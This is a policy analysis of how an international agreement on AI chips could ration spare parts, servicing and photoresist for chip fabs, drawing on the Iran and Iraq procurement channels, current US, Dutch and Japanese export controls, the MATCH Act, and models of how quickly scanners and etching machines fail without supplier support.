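The deal also shows that a stockpile limit can fail when a country makes the material itself. Iran enriched its own uranium, and the deal limited its stockpile to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in gas form, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021, and the IAEA later found that its stockpile had reached nearly 50 times the limit. A fab that depends on foreign photoresist could not rebuild its stock so easily, though it could seize any reserve stored in its own country.

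### Spare parts for Iraq's oil industry

The UN had earlier run a much larger spare-parts scheme in Iraq. The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Under the oil-for-food programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil again, but the money went into a UN-controlled account. Iraq could spend its share only on approved goods, at first mainly food and medicine.

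By 1998 Iraq's oil industry was too run-down to produce all the oil the country was allowed to sell. In June of that year, Security Council resolution 1175 let Iraq spend up to $300 million on parts and equipment for the industry in a six-month phase of the programme. Later resolutions renewed the allowance, and resolution 1293 doubled it to $600 million in March 2000.

A committee of all 15 UN Security Council members oversaw Iraq's purchases. Any member could put a contract on hold, and the United States placed most of the holds, often because it feared that Iraq could use the goods for military purposes. Inspectors under contract to the UN checked goods at the border, and oil specialists tracked the spare parts to the sites where Iraq was to install them.

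The holds often did more damage than the value of the held goods suggested, because a pump is useless without its motor or control system. UN officials complained about this repeatedly. In May 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1409, which created a list of goods with possible military uses. Contracts for goods not on the list no longer needed the committee's review. By the time it ended in 2003, the programme had delivered about $1.6 billion worth of oil parts and equipment, many times the volume that passed through the Iranian channel.

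A spending limit is easy to administer because officials only need to add up the contracts, but it would work poorly for fabs. The same $300 million could buy a balanced set of spares or a ten-year supply of one scarce component. Contract prices can also be false. In 2005, an independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments from companies trading under the programme. Much of it came from suppliers who inflated their prices and paid the difference back to Iraq. Limits on the number of parts or litres of photoresist would be harder to distort this way.

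### What carries over to chip factories

The Iranian channel could not handle as many purchases as fabs make. If 20 declared fabs each placed 100 orders a month for listed items, they would place 24,000 orders a year, compared with 52 proposals in the Iranian channel's first eight years. A working group that met every three weeks, as the Iranian channel's was supposed to, would face nearly 1,400 orders at each meeting.

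Delays would also matter more. ASML usually delivers a part within 24 hours, while the Iranian channel took 50 days on average to approve one. A fab that keeps a three-month stock of photoresist would have to reorder before using half of it, and an unexpected breakdown could stop a machine for weeks. Governments would therefore have to approve a ration for the whole year and let suppliers deliver against it, much like the 5-kilogram lots of uranium. They could save individual reviews for unusual requests, such as a photomask set for a new design.

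End-use certificates would be less useful for fabs than they were for Iran. In Iran's case, a false certificate would have hidden that a machine tool was going to a military workshop instead of a car factory. A fab could truthfully certify that a new laser was for a particular scanner, and then use that scanner to print forbidden AI chips. Inspectors who checked the laser would find it in the right scanner and not detect the violation. The procurement channel would therefore be only as reliable as the separate monitoring of what the fab makes.

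Protecting trade secrets would be another obstacle. The Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality* required governments to prevent unauthorised disclosure of the information in proposals, but officials from all seven states in the working group could see that information. Orders for photoresist could reveal a fab's output, and orders for parts could reveal which machines were malfunctioning. Neither Chinese nor American chipmakers would want a rival power's officials to have this data. A small technical staff could compare orders with use and tell governments only whether a fab had stayed within its ration, but governments would then have to trust the staff.

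Fabs are in one respect easier to control than Iran's nuclear programme was, because their main foreign suppliers are in a handful of countries that could all join the agreement. Iran could look for carbon fibre or capacitors in many countries, including some that knew little about the procurement channel. Suppliers and fabs could separately report the same deliveries, and inspectors could compare the reports. This would fix a flaw in the Iranian channel, which required only one side to report.

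However, suppliers' governments that join the agreement may seek exemptions from it. Russia and China used their position in the Iranian negotiations to exempt projects they were working on. The Netherlands, Japan or the United States might do the same for important customers, and China for its own toolmakers. Each exemption would be a way to build up stocks outside the ceiling.

The largest difference is that the buyers would be more powerful. Iran negotiated with all five permanent members of the Security Council and accepted limits that applied only to itself. China and the United States both have large chip industries, and both can veto Council resolutions. Neither is likely to accept a purchasing channel that restricts only its own fabs, or to let the Council decide what those fabs may buy. Supplier states would have to impose the cut-off under their own laws, which already require licenses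 to export some chipmaking parts. Negotiators could still borrow from the Iran deal's design, but Resolution 2231 states that its provisions set no precedent for any other state.

A great power could also use its vote in a procurement channel as leverage. A rejection in the Iranian working group might have denied a carmaker one machine tool, but in a channel for fabs it could shut down production lines worth billions of dollars. A government could block routine parts to win a tariff dispute while claiming to be worried about breakout. Iraq's experience suggests this is a practical risk, because the United States held up many contracts there for years, citing little more than a general concern about military use.

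Majority voting would weaken such threats. The JCPOA allowed it in disputes over inspectors' access to suspicious sites, where five of the eight parties could outvote the rest. The United States, its three European partners and the EU had exactly the five votes needed. China would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement for its own fabs.

A better option may be to let approved deliveries continue unless inspectors report a specific violation. Albright and Stricker criticised the JCPOA for having no penalty short of restoring all UN sanctions. Rationing would allow smaller penalties, such as cutting a week's supply for a minor breach. The drawback of letting deliveries continue is that a state under strong suspicion would keep receiving parts and photoresist while inspectors looked for proof.

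## How are chipmaking parts and servicing controlled today?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each use export controls to decide what their companies may sell to China and what work their engineers may do there, but no treaty limits the parts and materials a fab may buy. These controls are meant to hold back China's most advanced fabs, whereas a supply clause in an agreement would keep permitted fabs running. If a state left the agreement, though, supplier governments would probably use the same laws to cut it off. Officials already have to list parts and license repairs under these laws.

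### The American rules

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began controlling sales by destination as well as by product. A company now needs a licence to send almost any American item, even a rubber seal or a common solvent, to a Chinese fab that it knows makes advanced chips. The rule applies to fabs making processors of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or newer, or memory chips above certain densities. The department normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned fabs.

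The 2022 rules also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence to support production at these fabs, even if they handled only foreign parts. Within days, Lam Research and other American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese fabs, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

A year later, the department loosened the rule on people by exempting Americans who work for companies based in allied countries. An American employed by ASML could again repair a scanner in an advanced Chinese fab, but Lam, as an American company, still could not send anyone.

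The same update tightened controls on foreign-made machines. A foreign-made product bound for China normally falls under US law if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. For some older immersion scanners going to advanced Chinese fabs, the department cut that threshold to zero, so a single American component was enough to bring a scanner under US law.

In December 2024 the United States went further, using the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. The new version covers many types of chipmaking machine if they contain a single chip made with American tools, as nearly all of them do. However, it exempts more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own export controls.

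### The gap in servicing

ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. Since September 2023 it has needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion scanners, and a year later the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models that the US government had been licensing. Some spare parts and software need licences too. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

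The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including models they may no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk. ASML and Tokyo Electron can therefore maintain machines in fabs known to make advanced chips, while the American toolmakers Lam, KLA and Applied Materials cannot. In August 2024, news reports suggested the Dutch government would let some of ASML's licences for servicing and parts lapse at the end of the year, but ASML was still doing this work in 2026.

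The gap matters for a supply clause because a control that binds only some suppliers moves business to the others. A Chinese fab that loses support for its Lam etching machines has a good reason to buy its next ones from Tokyo Electron. The most advanced scanners have no alternative supplier, so the Dutch government's decision matters more than any other supplier country's.

### Annual licences for Korean-owned fabs

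The closest existing arrangement to a ration covers the Chinese fabs of two South Korean memory-chip makers, Samsung's in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi and Dalian. In 2022 the Commerce Department exempted them from the new controls for a year, and in 2023 it made the exemption open-ended. Approved suppliers could then ship American equipment and parts to them without a licence for each sale.

The department announced in August 2025 that it would end this arrangement, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". It estimated that the change would add about 1,000 licence applications a year. In late December, just before the old permissions expired, it approved licences covering all of 2026. These let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology up to set quantities, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). US law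 keeps licence details confidential, so the limits on machines, parts and materials are not public.

An annual limit is hard to set for parts that fail at random. Suppose a fab replaces a certain pump ten times a year on average, and failures are independent. If the licence allows 12 pumps a year, there is about a 21% chance that the fab will need more. Allowing 15 cuts that chance to about 5%. But if the fab depends on 50 kinds of part like this, each with a limit of 15, the chance that at least one runs out is still about 92%. To bring that below 10%, the licence would have to allow 20 of each part, twice the average need.

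A fab that always received its full allowance would then build up an extra year's supply each year, because the licences limit deliveries but not stocks. An agreement could prevent this by keeping the generous allowance but releasing each part only in exchange for a worn one.

The public dispute in 2026 was about expanding production rather than repairing machines. SK Hynix wanted American machines to fill empty clean-room space in Dalian. It argued that the extra output would help pay for two memory fabs in New York, where its Solidigm subsidiary plans to invest about $45 billion. AsiaOne reported that Solidigm executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, maintained that American tools should not expand or upgrade production in China, although the department had not formally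 refused the request.

In the same period, the two sides were negotiating a separate licence for the equipment needed to maintain the Dalian fab in 2027. At the start of November, less than two months before the 2026 licences were due to expire, SK Hynix still had no agreed terms for 2027. Annual renewal gives the supplier's government a regular chance to ask for something in return, and a possible $45 billion investment was being discussed during these talks.

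The dispute also shows a commercial problem with allowing only maintenance. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that SK Hynix needs to make more sophisticated memory chips in China to stay competitive. A fab that could not upgrade its technology would earn less each year as rivals improved, even if it could get every spare part it needed. Governments would probably ask that an agreement allow some modernisation, particularly for fabs that make no AI chips.

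### What the MATCH Act would change

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, mainly targets the gap in servicing. Its sponsors want to put companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restrictions as their American competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026).

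The bill introduced in April 2026 has two layers. The first would ban selling or servicing listed equipment anywhere in China or a few other countries. The list included every immersion scanner, regardless of precision, and several kinds of etching and deposition machines. Officials would add any other machine or component that none of these countries makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

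The second layer would cover particular facilities and reach much further down the supply chain. It would deny them almost any item that the United States can bring under its export rules, including foreign goods that contain any controlled American content or any chip made with American technology. The facilities include advanced fabs in China and any site ever owned or controlled by Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, or a Chinese toolmaker. Existing fabs still owned by companies from outside the listed countries would be exempt, so Samsung and SK Hynix would keep their separate arrangement.

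Applying the ban to companies closes a loophole in the current rules, which cover particular fabs. Chinese chipmakers could still buy advanced tools for their older fabs, as Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* explained. Spare parts are even easier to divert to restricted fabs because they are smaller and both kinds of fab may use the same model of machine.

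Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, parts and servicing. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) then approved a softened version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. An amendment had dropped the countrywide ban on one kind of etching machine, leaving immersion scanners as the only machines named for such a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Servicing at the listed facilities would still need a licence, but officials would no longer have to presume refusal.

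By July, senators planned to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was still unpublished the next day. Faisal reported that the text would keep the 150-day deadline and require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning the work.

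The effect on Chinese fabs would therefore depend on how officials used their discretion. A president who wanted a trade deal could approve most servicing, and a later president could refuse all of it without a new law.

The deadline would also give Chinese fabs time to stock up. A fab that bought parts at twice the rate it used them would gain five months' extra supply in 150 days, and eight months' with the full extension. By early December the bill had been public for eight months, so a fab that started buying at that rate in April 2026 could have more than a year's extra supply by the time the rules took effect. The original text mentions the risk of stockpiling machines during an extension. An export control cannot limit what a foreign fab already holds, but a stock ceiling agreed in advance could.

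### The dispute over the bill

Supporters argue that the current rules cost American companies money without denying China the service. ChinaTalk notes that servicing in China can provide up to a quarter of an allied company's income. The bill would also give the United States leverage over machines that China has already bought, which a ban on new sales cannot do. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think these machines would stop working within a year. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast predicted that China would be unable to make advanced chips for years without the machines and parts.

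The Dutch government objects to the United States making rules for Dutch companies. During a visit to Beijing in November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said his country was working to stop the US MATCH bill and opposed "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect" (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

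The Netherlands also has a large commercial interest. ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China, compared with about 16% in the United States, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is nearly all of ASML's annual sales in China, so it is best read as an upper limit, especially now that Congress has softened the servicing rules.

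Even a willing ally might miss the deadline. CSIS points out that Japan and the Netherlands would both need a demanding legislative process to adopt new controls on DUV equipment. A cut-off clause would raise the same difficulty, so supplier states would have to pass the necessary laws when they joined an agreement. Otherwise, a state that broke out of the agreement could run its fabs at full speed while the suppliers' parliaments debated.

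American pressure on allies has failed before. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from helping build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. A similar revolt is less likely now, according to ChinaTalk, because the United States has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and both already tolerate some American enforcement abroad. That seems plausible for a single law, but a cut-off after breakout might have to last for years. Allies would be more likely to maintain it if they had agreed to it beforehand than if they were acting under threat.

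Another reason for caution is that memory chips became scarce in late 2025 as AI data centres bought more of them. CXMT and YMTC are China's largest makers of the two main kinds, so cutting off their supply of parts could raise phone and computer prices worldwide. The exemption for Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Critics also argue that the bill would speed up the growth of China's own toolmaking industry.

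### Retaliation with rare earths

China can answer a cut-off by withholding materials that other countries' factories need. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States issued new chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials used in electronics. In April 2025, after large American tariff increases, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings.

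The dispute escalated in late September of that year, when the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would review uses in advanced chips and chipmaking machines case by case. The policy resembled the American foreign direct product rule, but it was based on Chinese minerals instead of American technology.

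The two governments suspended both measures for a year in November 2025. The United States has since extended its suspension, but only from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). If the defence bill passes into law in late December with the MATCH Act attached, the act would become law shortly before that suspension ends. Beijing has already denounced the plan to attach the act and two other chip measures to the bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

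Fab parts and supplies also contain rare earths. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with a compound of yttrium, one of the seven metals, so that the gases erode the walls more slowly. Some polishing slurries use grains of cerium oxide, and the motors that move a wafer inside a scanner contain rare-earth magnets. A long Chinese ban could therefore make spare parts scarce for American, Korean and Taiwanese fabs as well.

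China's mineral exports partly offset its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. If the United States left an agreement, it might lose Chinese minerals, just as China would lose Dutch parts if it left. China's threat is weaker, because other countries can expand mining and refining more easily than they can copy an immersion scanner, but the minerals might make a supply clause look less one-sided to Chinese negotiators. They also make enforcing the clause riskier, because China could retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in 2025, China's retaliation shut down Honda factories as far away as Mexico, according to CSIS.

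### Drawing the list and defining repair

The MATCH Act's test for its list is whether China already makes a comparable product in high volume. This is a good starting point for a supply clause because it would focus controls on inputs that a government leaving the agreement could not replace. In April, however, the sponsors fixed the test at the date of enactment, so a part that Chinese firms learned to make in 2028 could stay on the list, taking up officials' time without slowing anyone down. The amended text in the US House of Representatives (2026) requires a new review of key equipment every year for five years. This would suit an agreement better if each review applied the test afresh.

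Turning the test into a list of parts is harder. In June, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) suggested candidates including the light sources of DUV scanners, lasers, optics, the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat during processing, the generators that power the gases in an etching machine, and the circuits that tune that power. The list is short for such complex machines, and most of the items are made only by specialist firms. The sponsors also asked officials to work out how to judge whether China could make a comparable product, so they had not settled this themselves.

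The list would also settle whether laser makers could keep supplying a DUV scanner that ASML could no longer work on, which ChinaTalk found unclear in the original bill. The laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. A supply clause would have to name the part and cover every company that makes or installs it.

American controls are harder to apply to process consumables. The United States can claim control over a Japanese laser because it contains chips, but Japanese photoresist contains none. Unless the photoresist's maker used American ingredients or technology, the United States would have only a weak legal claim to control it. Cutting off the supply would therefore depend mainly on Japan's own laws.

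The MATCH Act's original definition of servicing covers repair, calibration, training, software updates, process adjustments and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote, so it does not have to separate repairs from upgrades. The annual licences for Korean fabs do have to make that distinction. The Act's broad definition leaves few loopholes, but an agreement meant to keep declared fabs running has to permit much of the work it covers.

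Putting a new machine in an empty room, as in Dalian, is plainly an expansion, but repairs and updates that improve existing machines are harder to classify. If a supplier has stopped making an old circuit board, the replacement may be faster. A software update that fixes a fault may also let a scanner process more wafers an hour. If an update made ten scanners 10% faster, the fab would gain the equivalent of an eleventh without importing one. Better calibration can also align successive layers more precisely, and the US uses this precision to decide which immersion scanners to control most strictly.

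Judging the machine's performance would be more reliable than judging the part. Inspectors could record each scanner's speed and alignment when a state declares the fab, and suppliers would then be allowed to restore those figures but not improve on them. The fab's own engineers could still improve a machine by adjusting the process, so inspectors would have to repeat the measurements after the supplier's staff had left.

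## How fast do chipmaking machines fail without spare parts and service?

A scanner's speed and alignment get worse with use, and its supplier's parts and engineers restore them. If a state left an agreement and suppliers cut it off, its machines would stop at different times, because some parts last weeks and others decades. Many machines would keep exposing wafers after losing the accuracy that advanced chips require.

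### DUV scanners

The best published lifetime figures are for lasers. A DUV laser makes light by firing electric discharges through a gas that contains fluorine. The discharges erode the electrodes inside the laser chamber, so engineers measure the chamber's life in pulses. Cymer used to service its immersion lasers every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy fab (Cymer, 2017). It then redesigned the chamber to run for 40 billion pulses. By 2020 it was selling a laser that could go a year between scheduled services, according to Photonics Media's *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020).

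Cymer's earlier figures imply about 4 billion pulses a month. At that rate, the replacement intervals in Thomasnet's *ArF Light Source Targets Immersion Lithography Tools* mean that the two chambers in an older Gigaphoton laser would last roughly five and seven months, and two of its mirrors would last only about three months. Newer parts last much longer. In 2018, *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* gave lifetimes of 70 billion pulses for a chamber and 110 billion for the module that narrows the light's range of wavelengths. At the same rate, the chamber would last about a year and a half and the module more than two years.

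A laser can keep running after its service is due. Cymer replaces several parts in one visit to limit interruptions, so it probably removes some before they wear out. A fab without a supplier could keep using an old chamber, but the light might become less stable and the laser might break down suddenly.

Laser light also ages the optics. Nikon Precision, part of the Japanese scanner maker Nikon, noted that longer pulses reduce the risk of damage to a scanner's lens elements. Lens damage is rarer than laser wear but much harder to fix, because the lens contains many pieces of glass that technicians must align almost perfectly.

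A nozzle around the bottom of the lens supplies the film of water and sucks it away. A worn or dirty nozzle leaves bubbles and droplets, which cause defects. Two stages below the nozzle carry wafers at high speed while sensors track their position. A Chinese columnist cited by Asia Times says that removing a stage without factory calibration can destroy an alignment that field engineers can't easily restore.

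Makers seldom publish lifetimes for lenses, nozzles, stages or sensors, but the machines as a whole are reliable. With full support, DUV scanners were available about 95% of the time in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019).

### EUV scanners

An EUV scanner needs new parts far more often. It makes light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. A droplet generator forces the tin through a fine nozzle. WikiChip Fuse reported that the generator's lifetime rose from around 100 hours in 2014 to over 1,000 hours (about six weeks of continuous use) in 2019. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, ASML, 2019) reported an average of more than 700 hours in customers' fabs.

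The collector, a mirror 65 centimetres wide, gathers the light from each flash and sends it into the scanner. The flashes also spray tin onto the mirror. Böwering and Meier (2020) explained in *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces* that a spot reflects almost no light once the deposit on it is more than a few nanometres thick. Hydrogen in the chamber turns thin deposits into a gas that pumps can remove, but it works too slowly on thick splashes. Engineers eventually have to swap the collector and clean it elsewhere.

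By 2021 a collector lost 10% of its reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous firing, according to a summary of an ASML talk by Chen in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. A fab can compensate by moving each wafer more slowly under the light. At that rate of loss, the light would fall by half after about eight months of nonstop firing if each loss is 10% of the original light, or about ten months if it is 10% of what remains. Exposures would then take twice as long. ASML's rating of 220 wafers an hour for its newer machine assumes a clean collector, according to *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023).

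A fab that had lost its supplier could try to clean its own collectors. Böwering and Meier seeded tin splashes with a brittle form of tin and cooled them to between −30°C and −50°C, and the splashes crumbled in less than a day. However, the samples were at most about 15 centimetres wide, and a production collector's reflective coating would also have to survive repeated cleaning.

The German company TRUMPF makes the laser that hits the tin, which is available more than 99% of the time, according to Schilling in *The reliability of our products is crucial*. TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to do over 95% of the servicing and sends its own specialists for the rest. A fab that had learned everything ASML's engineers know would still need TRUMPF for the hardest repairs.

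The mirrors deeper inside the machine age more slowly. Even in a very clean vacuum, stray molecules can leave about 0.01 nanometres of carbon on a mirror each day (van Kampen, 2016), or nearly 4 nanometres a year. Water vapour also oxidises the mirrors. ASML has to limit both effects to make the optics last for years.

If each droplet generator lasts 700 hours, an EUV scanner running nonstop would use about a dozen a year. A three-month stock ceiling would therefore allow only three spares per scanner. Droplet generators probably last longer now than in 2019, but the ceiling would still matter unless they lasted many times longer than 700 hours.

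### Etching and deposition machines

In an etching machine, a ring around the wafer keeps the electric field uniform up to the wafer's edge. As the ring erodes, charged particles hit the edge at the wrong angle and etch features there to the wrong width. Precise Ceramic, which sells these rings, warns that a fab can ruin chips at the edges of thousands of wafers before it notices.

In an example from Precise Ceramic, which sells the rings, a machine uses 20 quartz rings or two silicon carbide rings for every 100,000 wafers. At 20 wafers an hour, a quartz ring would last ten days and a silicon carbide one more than three months. The figures are illustrative, and the company uses them to promote the more expensive ring. If they are roughly right, a government planning to leave an agreement could stretch its stock by switching to silicon carbide first. This is another reason to set a stock ceiling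 in months of use.

The electrostatic chuck that holds the wafer has seals to protect its copper and plastic layers from plasma, the electrically charged gas that etches the wafer. Greene Tweed's *Best Practices for Protecting Extending the Life of Electrostatic Chucks* (2024) explains that plasma can reach these layers through a gap beside the seal ring. The chuck may then spark or fail to hold the wafer properly. Losing a seal can therefore force a fab to replace the chuck, which costs much more than the seal.

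Vacuum pumps wear out as they draw corrosive gas and powder from the chamber. The generators that power the plasma are more reliable. Schilling reports that TRUMPF puts their failure rate at 1%, but doesn't give the period. If the rate is annual, a fab with 1,000 generators would lose about ten a year. Customers replace a failed generator with a working one and send the broken one to a TRUMPF service centre, so few fabs have had reason to learn how to repair them.

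### Losing alignment before losing the machine

Fab staff notice immediately when a generator or laser fails. Loss of alignment is harder to notice because the scanner still runs, and the only sign may be a gradual fall in yield, the share of chips that work.

Engineers call the error in placing one layer on top of another overlay. For one recent EUV scanner, the NXE:3600D, Maas and colleagues gave a limit of 1.1 nanometres for the overlay between machines and 1.7 nanometres for the overlay on the finished product. The second figure includes errors from other steps. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the other steps contribute about 1.3 nanometres:

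√(1.7² − 1.1²) ≈ 1.3

If wear doubled the scanner's error to 2.2 nanometres, the total would rise to

√(2.2² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.6

The fab would still print at full speed, but with about 50% more error in every layer. Advanced chips made with immersion scanners are especially vulnerable, because the several exposures for one layer must line up with each other as well as with the layers below.

A scanner that can no longer make AI chips may still be good enough for older kinds of chips. A cut-off would therefore reduce production of the most advanced chips first, which suits an agreement aimed at AI. The government could respond by using its most accurate scanners for AI chips and the others for layers with coarser patterns. The fab could also correct some of the drift using its measuring instruments, as long as those stayed accurate.

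A ration on consumables would limit a fab's output more as its yield fell. If the share of chips that work dropped from 60% to 40%, the fab would get a third fewer working chips from each litre of photoresist.

### How long experts think the machines would last

The experts cited by ChinaTalk who expect machines in China to stop within a year are among the more pessimistic. ChinaTalk's own writer doubted that Chinese fabs would halt suddenly, because most of the engineers who service the machines are local and would stay. The writer expected parts to be the bigger problem, but admitted that nobody knew what would happen.

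*Lithography*, a 2024 article also published by ChinaTalk, gives a more optimistic view. It was written under the pen name Lithos Graphien by a specialist with decades in the lithography industry. According to the article, ASML's immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part. Even if ASML's Dutch licences for parts lapsed at the end of 2024, as then seemed likely, Lithos Graphien thought the affected scanners would work "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", though without parts each would eventually become useless.

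Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned at the time that the same machines might be inoperable by 2025. ASML kept servicing machines in China, so neither forecast was tested.

In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that a ban on servicing would not necessarily stop the machines. He predicted that other companies would take over the work at once, according to 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*. He said that this had already happened with some other toolmakers' machines, and that the fabs using them were still running. Fouquet has better information than almost anyone, but also a strong commercial reason to oppose the ban. The other toolmakers were probably the American ones that left in 2022, whose etching and deposition machines are easier to keep running than scanners.

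EUV scanners are forecast to fail much sooner. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the machines need such frequent upkeep that they would quickly stop without ASML's parts (Taipei Times, 2024). This fits the published lifetimes of droplet generators and collectors. Such stoppages would affect fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but not in China.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Fouquet was talking about losing ASML's engineers, while Lithos Graphien was mainly concerned with losing parts, which are harder to replace than engineers. Some people also call a machine inoperable once it no longer meets its specification, but a government in a hurry might accept a scanner that ran slowly and ruined half its chips. Few of the forecasts state how many spares the fabs would have at the start, or whether engineers would strip some machines to repair others.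 A simple model shows how much those two assumptions matter.

### A fleet of 100 machines

Suppose a state has 100 identical machines and each needs five critical parts. Each part lasts three years on average and is equally likely to fail at any time. The chance that one part still works after t years is then e^(−t/3). A machine needs all five, so its chance of still running is

e^(−5t/3)

If a machine depends on five parts that fail independently and at a constant rate, and each lasts three years on average, then without spares it runs for an average of about seven months before one of them fails. The chance that it is still running after a year is about 19%.

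Cannibalising stopped machines for parts keeps many more machines running. After a year, about 72 of the original 100 parts of each type still work, so if engineers can move parts freely between machines, they can assemble about 72 complete machines. Without sharing, most of those working parts would sit in machines that had stopped because a different part failed.

A full fleet of 100 machines uses about 33 of each part a year, so 50 spares of each would keep all the machines running for about 18 months before the decline begins. The table gives the average number of machines still running in each case.

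| Time since cut-off | No spares, no sharing | No spares, cannibalisation | 50 spares of each part, then cannibalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 43 | 85 | 100 |
| 1 year | 19 | 72 | 100 |
| 2 years | 4 | 51 | 85 |
| 3 years | 1 | 37 | 61 |

Chance variation would make the results slightly worse, because some parts would fail more often than average and the scarcest part limits the whole fleet. With five types of part, a cannibalised fleet would probably have about 67 working machines after a year, rather than 72. With 50 spares of each part, the first shortage would come after about 15 months.

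Over two years, 100 machines could provide 200 machine-years of work. With no spares and no sharing of parts between machines, they would provide about 58. Sharing parts (cannibalisation) raises this to 146, and the 50 spares raise it to 196. In this example, sharing parts adds more machine-years than the spares do.

This weakens the case for a strict ceiling on long-lived parts. With cannibalisation, a 12-month stock would give 185 machine-years over two years, and a three-month stock would give 158, or 15% less. For a consumable with no domestic supply, lowering the ceiling from 12 months to three cuts output by 75%. The effect is smaller for parts because those already installed have years of life left and serve as a reserve, while a fab uses up its photoresist.

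A ceiling works much better for parts that wear out quickly. Stopped EUV scanners would provide few useful droplet generators, because even new ones last only weeks. Laser chambers fall in between. If just one of the five parts in the model lasted 18 months instead of three years, 51 machines rather than 72 would still be running after a year with cannibalisation. An agreement could therefore concentrate on a few short-lived parts.

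Assuming that parts fail at random overstates how many machines would still run in later years. Laser chambers and seals wear out with use, so few last several times their average life. If every part instead lasted exactly three years and the fleet began with parts of evenly mixed ages, then with cannibalisation 67 machines would run after one year, 33 after two and none after three.

A government with a large fleet can also take parts from machines it doesn't need. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that China has 350 advanced lithography machines. If the government needed only 50 of them for AI chips, it could use the other 300 for parts. On the original assumptions, the 50 would need about 17 of each part a year, so the idle machines could supply them for 18 years. The real period would be much shorter, because parts can deteriorate in storage and different models don't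 share all their parts. China would also lose the other chips that the 300 machines make. Even so, inspectors who counted only the spares in warehouses would miss most of the state's supply. A national stock ceiling should include parts in idle machines, and an agreement might require states to dismantle machines they no longer need.

### Moving parts between machines

The model assumes that any part will fit any machine, which is partly true for scanners. Lithos Graphien noted that controlled and uncontrolled scanners share most spare parts, which would let a government strip scanners in older fabs to keep advanced ones running. Lenses and stages are much harder to transfer, because technicians adjust each one to its machine.

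It also assumes enough skilled workers. In the first year, the cannibalised fleet would have about 142 failures. Engineers would strip 28 of the failed machines and use their parts to repair the other 114 failures, more than two a week. If each repair took a week, about two machines would be out of use at any time. If each took a month, including recalibration, nine or ten would be. These delays would reduce output but wouldn't cancel the benefit of cannibalisation.

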